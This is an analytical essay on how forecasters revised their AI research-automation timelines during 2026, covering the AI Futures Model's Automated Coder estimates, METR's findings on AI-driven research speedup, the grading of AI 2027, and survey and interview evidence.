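The AI Futures Model simulates AI progress, including how AI helps with research. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI. To predict when this will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute such an AI would require. The modellers first based this estimate on METR's time horizons. They guessed how long a task an Automated Coder should be able to complete 80% of the time, then extended the time horizon trend to that length.

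Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The best public models then had an 80% horizon of a bit over an hour, according to Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 11 doublings away, so steady four-month doublings would reach that in late 2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, so he must have expected the doublings to speed up. People disagree strongly about whether they will, and the AI Futures Project admits that it isn't clear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

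In August the group added two other methods. Its favourite starts from coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't make software engineers any faster, so a simple version of the method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

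| Estimate changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Today's uplift is only 1.04 | April 2030 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |

The doubling time matters a lot, but the evidence for it is poor. Estimates from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean doubling every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Mythos Preview was also unusually good for its date, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the true doubling time was longer.

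The third method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the modellers extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company with an Automated Coder. They assumed revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year and would slow. Anthropic's latest quarter implies growth of about 4.7-fold a year, slightly below that range.

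All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. However, he supplied the estimates for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had made the estimates. The group also acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### The dates moved, and so did the milestone

Each date in the table is a median, except in the last row, where the forecasters say only that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027.

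| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | | |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's forecast changed more between August and November than his headline dates show. The August date was for automating coding, while the November date was for automating all AI research, which he had expected to come about a year after coding. Lifland's forecast changed even more. In August he gave a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

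The main reason for the forecast change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was METR's assessment of Anthropic. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The forecasters used that figure, but even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. They therefore discarded the simulated histories that didn't match the speedup. In the remaining ones, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

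This procedure assumes that the model describes AI progress correctly and that only the probabilities of its different histories need to change. But a result to which the model gave such a low probability is also a reason to doubt the model. If AI can speed up research a great deal while far from replacing researchers, progress in the remaining histories will be too fast. Lifland and colleagues looked for such mistakes but reached no firm conclusions, and they published within a week of METR's report because they thought the matter was urgent.

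They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives the second half of 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of their uplift gives mid-2028. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027. These results are more reassuring than the February date because they don't depend on the full model, but most of them rely on one company's records from an unusually fast year.

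The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The group's scenario *AI 2027* contained enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most descriptive predictions were on schedule.

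| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, from a start of 72% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Time horizons follow the forecast model's central path | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The last result looks worse against the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace that graph predicted. The overall grade of 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight, whereas averaging the individual predictions gives 75%.

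By August the authors had raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Their biggest errors for 2026 were about politics and public opinion. China had apparently not merged its AI projects, and one survey showed no growth in public attention to AI. Kokotajlo also used the grade to forecast that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

In both gradings, AI's help with research was behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it helped at the start. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the same quantity five months ahead of the scenario, but this reversal rests on a single assessment.

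### A speedup that few forecasters expected

Greenblatt had expected AI to make overall progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that in April AI helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as if they worked 1.6 times as fast. He estimated that overall progress was only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast, partly because he thought software accounted for perhaps 60% to 80% of it.

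His estimate should be compared with 1.7, the part of the speedup due to AI in METR's figures, not with METR's full doubling. By his formula, a speedup of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of 3 to 4, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The AI Futures Project reported in August that he had privately estimated the uplift at 1.7. So if METR is right, AI was helping researchers at least twice as much as he thought.

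An earlier forecast of his is harder to score. In *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*, he gave a 15% chance that AI able to do only eight-hour tasks somewhat reliably would more than double the pace of progress. METR's latest tests suggest that AI is well past that level, but OpenAI's count of finished research tasks suggests that AI hasn't reached it.

For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters, who had outstanding forecasting records on other topics. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

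METR's finding at Anthropic makes 8% look low, but it doesn't settle that question, because it covers one year, one company and a doubling over a different baseline. Participants in the study also said what would change their minds. On the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups' medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of their disagreement disappeared. Success at day-long research tasks would have changed little, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

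The groups disagreed much more about consequences. For every event they considered, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold speedup. Experts generally thought such a speedup implied human-level AI, while superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. With so few participants, the medians could easily have been different. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

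### Who changed their minds in November

Christiano, who proposed the doubling test for takeoff speeds and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that time closer to 10% than to 1%. He once thought a slow takeoff more likely than a fast one, but now thinks people could have very little chance of competing with AI even if it was trained entirely inside a data centre. If so, AI wouldn't need years of experience in ordinary jobs before it could outcompete people.

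Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. METR's report influenced him, as did Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. His main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI struggled with school competitions in 2024 and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours.

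Toby Ord has objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to. Mathematicians want to understand things, but an AI company mostly wants a method that works, even if nobody knows why. He thinks much of AI research consists of persistently combining known ideas, which AI already does well. This is a good answer to Ord, but AI research differs from mathematics in an important way, because its results can be much harder to check. A computer can check a proof with little compute, while checking a new training method may take thousands of chips for weeks.

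### Who did not

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still doubts that better AI researchers can get many years of progress out of a fixed supply of chips and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he told Patel that he gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The two agreed that even Erdil's lower estimate is high enough to justify serious planning. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

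Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then argued against the new forecasts in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He says that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but people who expect a long wait usually think the difficult part comes afterwards, such as gathering data from other fields, so the report should not change their minds about that.

He also thinks the uplift needed to explain METR's result is implausible. Under Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers worked 7 times as fast with AI would rather fire 98% of them than give up AI. OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade, and the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

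That question is better than asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them say what they would give up. But the 1.3 figure excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it comes from OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. It therefore weakens the case for an uplift of 7 or 12 but doesn't show that the true uplift is close to 1.3.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

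### What AI researchers say in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They found participants through papers on the subject, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such AI, and how to manage the risks.

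Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Participants at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles, such as AI's inability to recognise a groundbreaking idea before anyone has tested it.

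Company researchers see unpublished results, which is a reason to listen to them. One said he had repeatedly watched sceptics' arguments fail. But people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Academics have the opposite incentive, since some fear that colleagues will think them cranks if they talk about an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject.

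Economists rarely appear in these groups, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes prominent economists alongside AI scientists, company staff and policy experts. Economists' published work is generally more cautious than the November forecasts. Examples include Nordhaus's tests and Jones and Tonetti's weak links. But this work is mostly about economic output, so it doesn't contradict a forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027.

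### Does anyone ask which comes first?

Forecasters rarely ask directly whether AI will automate research or ordinary work first. The AI Futures Project's milestones put AI research before all other white-collar work, but that order is built into its model and isn't a finding.

Field and colleagues came closest when they asked whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it for themselves and a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought the decision would depend on the company or the government, or expected companies to sell weaker versions.

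Their reasons resemble the economic arguments about how a developer would divide its AI workers between internal and outside use. Twelve interviewees mentioned keeping an advantage over rivals as a reason for internal use, and ten mentioned the shortage of chips. One guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. Ten mentioned the need for revenue as a reason for outside use. A researcher at a leading company saw "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because AI companies know so little about other fields.

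Answers to that question suggest that many AI researchers expect the strongest systems to do research before customers can use them. They don't show which kind of work AI will automate first, because a company could keep its best model for research while an older one transforms accounting.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies to a reader who objected that AI wasn't doing much in his own job. Patel says he had spent a year and a half arguing that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He still expects AI to automate AI research first, and the better AI that follows to do the other jobs.

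### Similar dates for different events

Mowshowitz lists several things that people may mean by a timeline, including when AI reaches some ability, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions stop mattering. The main forecasts are about quite different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
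| Greenblatt, in April | Full automation of AI R&D | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 33% by November 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
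| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |

Greenblatt's figure, from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), was double his previous one, but he gave it seven months before METR's report. The last two rows come from the survey discussed by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The two dates are 69 years apart, probably because many people give a later date when they picture whole jobs instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines, but it is hard to believe that this would take 69 years if the machines were better at everything. They also report that framing the same definition differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

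Survey answers can also depend on the units used. Tadepalli suspects that staff who say AI makes them 12 times as productive would hesitate to say it makes them 1,100% more productive, although the two mean the same thing.

Readers can also misread a carefully worded question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which of three scenarios would best match reality, but a summary reported the result as a 28% chance of the slow scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that someone can think the slow scenario is the closest of the three without expecting all of its details to come true. The institute agreed to correct the summary.

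### How much weight to give these forecasts

Forecasters have usually underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that experts underestimated progress on several benchmarks.

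This is a reason to expect change sooner than the 2047 survey suggests, but a weaker reason to expect it as soon as 2027, because those forecasts were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, which can rise quickly without AI becoming able to run a research programme. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In one survey about 2025, they expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified and the result was 81%, although they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the respondents tended to be junior, to expect human-level AI fairly soon and to see a high risk of catastrophe, so they weren't typical experts.

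The November forecasts shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence for an early date, because METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's forecast and an important influence on Patel's. If METR overestimated AI's share of the speedup, both forecasts will be too early.

Changes to a model can also shift a forecast more than new evidence does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that when the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved by three to five years, more than all the evidence since April had moved it. Earlier that year, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) had moved one of Lifland's medians for a similar milestone from 2027 to 2029 within a month. A forecast that gives a particular month is therefore far less precise than it looks.

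Forecasts are more useful when the same people answer the same question repeatedly, because changes in the answers can't come from new wording or different respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute began doing this with its panel in 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Forecasts are also useful when forecasters specify what evidence would change them. METR's pilot did this with month-long research projects, and its result gives both sides evidence to watch for.

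Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts as they use military scenarios, preparing for dangerous possibilities without first agreeing how likely they are. They suggest that once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, or does more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plan that assumes a long wait. METR's latest tests suggest that the best models are already close to the first threshold.
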